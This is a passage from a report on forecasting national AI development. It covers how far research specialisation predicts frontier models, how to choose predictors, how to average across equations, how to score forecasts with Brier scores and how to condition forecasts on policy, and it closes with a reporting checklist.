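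*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) takes a similar approach. It sorts about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics and treats two topics as related if the same authors wrote about both. Countries were more likely to develop new specialisms in topics related to their existing ones. Papers that fitted a country's strengths well were about four times as likely to be among the most-cited 5 per cent as papers that fitted them badly.

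The study's data end before ChatGPT's release, and it does not test whether research specialisms lead to frontier models. The patterns it describes would not have helped much in predicting where those models emerged. Germany, like the United States, specialised in language processing, but had no model on Microsoft's list. China specialised mostly in computer vision and classical statistical methods, yet Chinese developers went on to build the strongest language models outside the United States. Measuring specialisation as a share of a country's own papers removes the effect of size, which seems to matter a great deal for training large models.

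Relatedness may be more useful to a government that wants a place in the AI supply chain and is choosing which component to make or which research field to fund.

### Using national indicators more carefully

Forecasters who keep using national indicators can avoid several of the problems described earlier by choosing their predictors on theoretical grounds and publishing the list before looking at the results. There are so few successes that they should use only two or three. Reasonable choices would be how far a country lagged the year before, the compute available to its leading developer and its access to foreign chips.

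Averaging across equations is safer than picking one. For the unusual country from the start of this report, with 500,000 H100-equivalents and only 1,000 researchers, the equation using compute alone predicts a lag of 3.6 months, the one using talent alone predicts 21.6 months, and the one using both predicts 18 months. Weighting these predictions by how well the five-country data support each equation gives an average of 19 months. The spread is more informative than the average because it shows that the forecast depends heavily on the choice of equation, and the data provide very little evidence for making that choice.

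Researchers should also save each dataset as its publisher first released it. Epoch AI's count of notable models with known training compute falls slightly after 2021, but in a copy of the database from a year earlier, the fall started sooner. Part of the apparent decline is therefore probably due to slow reporting. Testing an old forecasting method on today's database uses information that nobody had at the time.

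Forecasts should give ranges or probabilities instead of ranks. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its capabilities index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare two models directly. Forecasters could use these estimates to state the chance that South Korea's best model is ahead of France's.

Probabilities also make forecasts easy to score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Suppose that three of ten countries are near the frontier, and that a persistence baseline gives each of them a 90 per cent chance of staying there and each of the others a 5 per cent chance of joining. One of the three then drops out and one newcomer joins. The baseline scores 0.175. Suppose a rival forecast had given 80 per cent to each of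 the two countries that stayed, 60 per cent to the one that dropped out, 30 per cent to the newcomer and 10 per cent to each of the other six. It would score 0.099, which is 43 per cent lower.

A forecaster could beat the baseline once by luck, so showing skill would require beating it repeatedly. Reporting a separate score without the United States and China would also help, since predicting those two takes little skill.

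### Can any method cope with policy and luck?

A sceptic could say that a few decisions by governments and founders matter more than anything a forecaster can measure. The US government has reversed its policies on chip exports and on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and Moonshot exists because one researcher returned to China.

Forecasters can deal with some of this by giving a separate forecast for each possible policy. Suppose a Korean developer has a 30 per cent chance of being within six months of the frontier at the end of 2027 if the United States keeps selling it chips, and a 5 per cent chance if sales stop. If there is an 80 per cent chance that sales continue, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5, or 25 per cent. If sales stop, readers can ignore the 30 per cent forecast and judge the 5 per cent one.

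*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) uses a related method. It describes four futures, defined by whether AI progress is fast or slow and whether the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives is large or small. This helps governments find policies that work in several futures, such as controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain. But the paper gives no probabilities for these futures, so no outcome could show the forecast to be wrong.

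Founders are harder to account for. Nobody can predict who will start the next Moonshot, but researchers can count how often new companies get close to the frontier and under what conditions. That gives a rate for a group of countries but little information about any one of them. For a country with one developer, a justified forecast may be a probability close to the group's average.

Part of the objection has no answer, because a forecast that depends mainly on whether one government will sell chips to another can be no better than the forecaster's guess about that decision. Statistics on talent or electricity will not improve the guess.

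### A reporting checklist

Epoch AI's projection of model counts reports its inputs, alternative scenarios, sensitivity to each input, past errors and limitations. A national forecast could do the same on one page.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Frontier or near-frontier, with the lag in months, the test of capability and the target date |
| Credit | The rule for assigning joint, foreign-owned and adapted models to countries |
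| Unit | Company, country or coalition, and how the forecaster combined the separate chances |
| Predictors | A dated list, fixed before the analysis, that marks any predictor reflecting past success |
| Measurement | The unit for compute (H100-equivalents or gigawatts), and whether the count is by location, owner or user |
| Data | A saved copy of the data as first published, with estimated or filled-in values marked |
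| Equations | Every equation tried, and the weight each one received |
| Growth | The assumed growth in cost and compute, and the result if the frontier moves faster |
| Policy | The main policy assumption, and the forecast if it fails |
| Uncertainty | A probability or range for every country |
| Baseline | The persistence forecast for the same countries and date |
| Scoring | The scoring rule, the date of scoring and the results of earlier forecasts |
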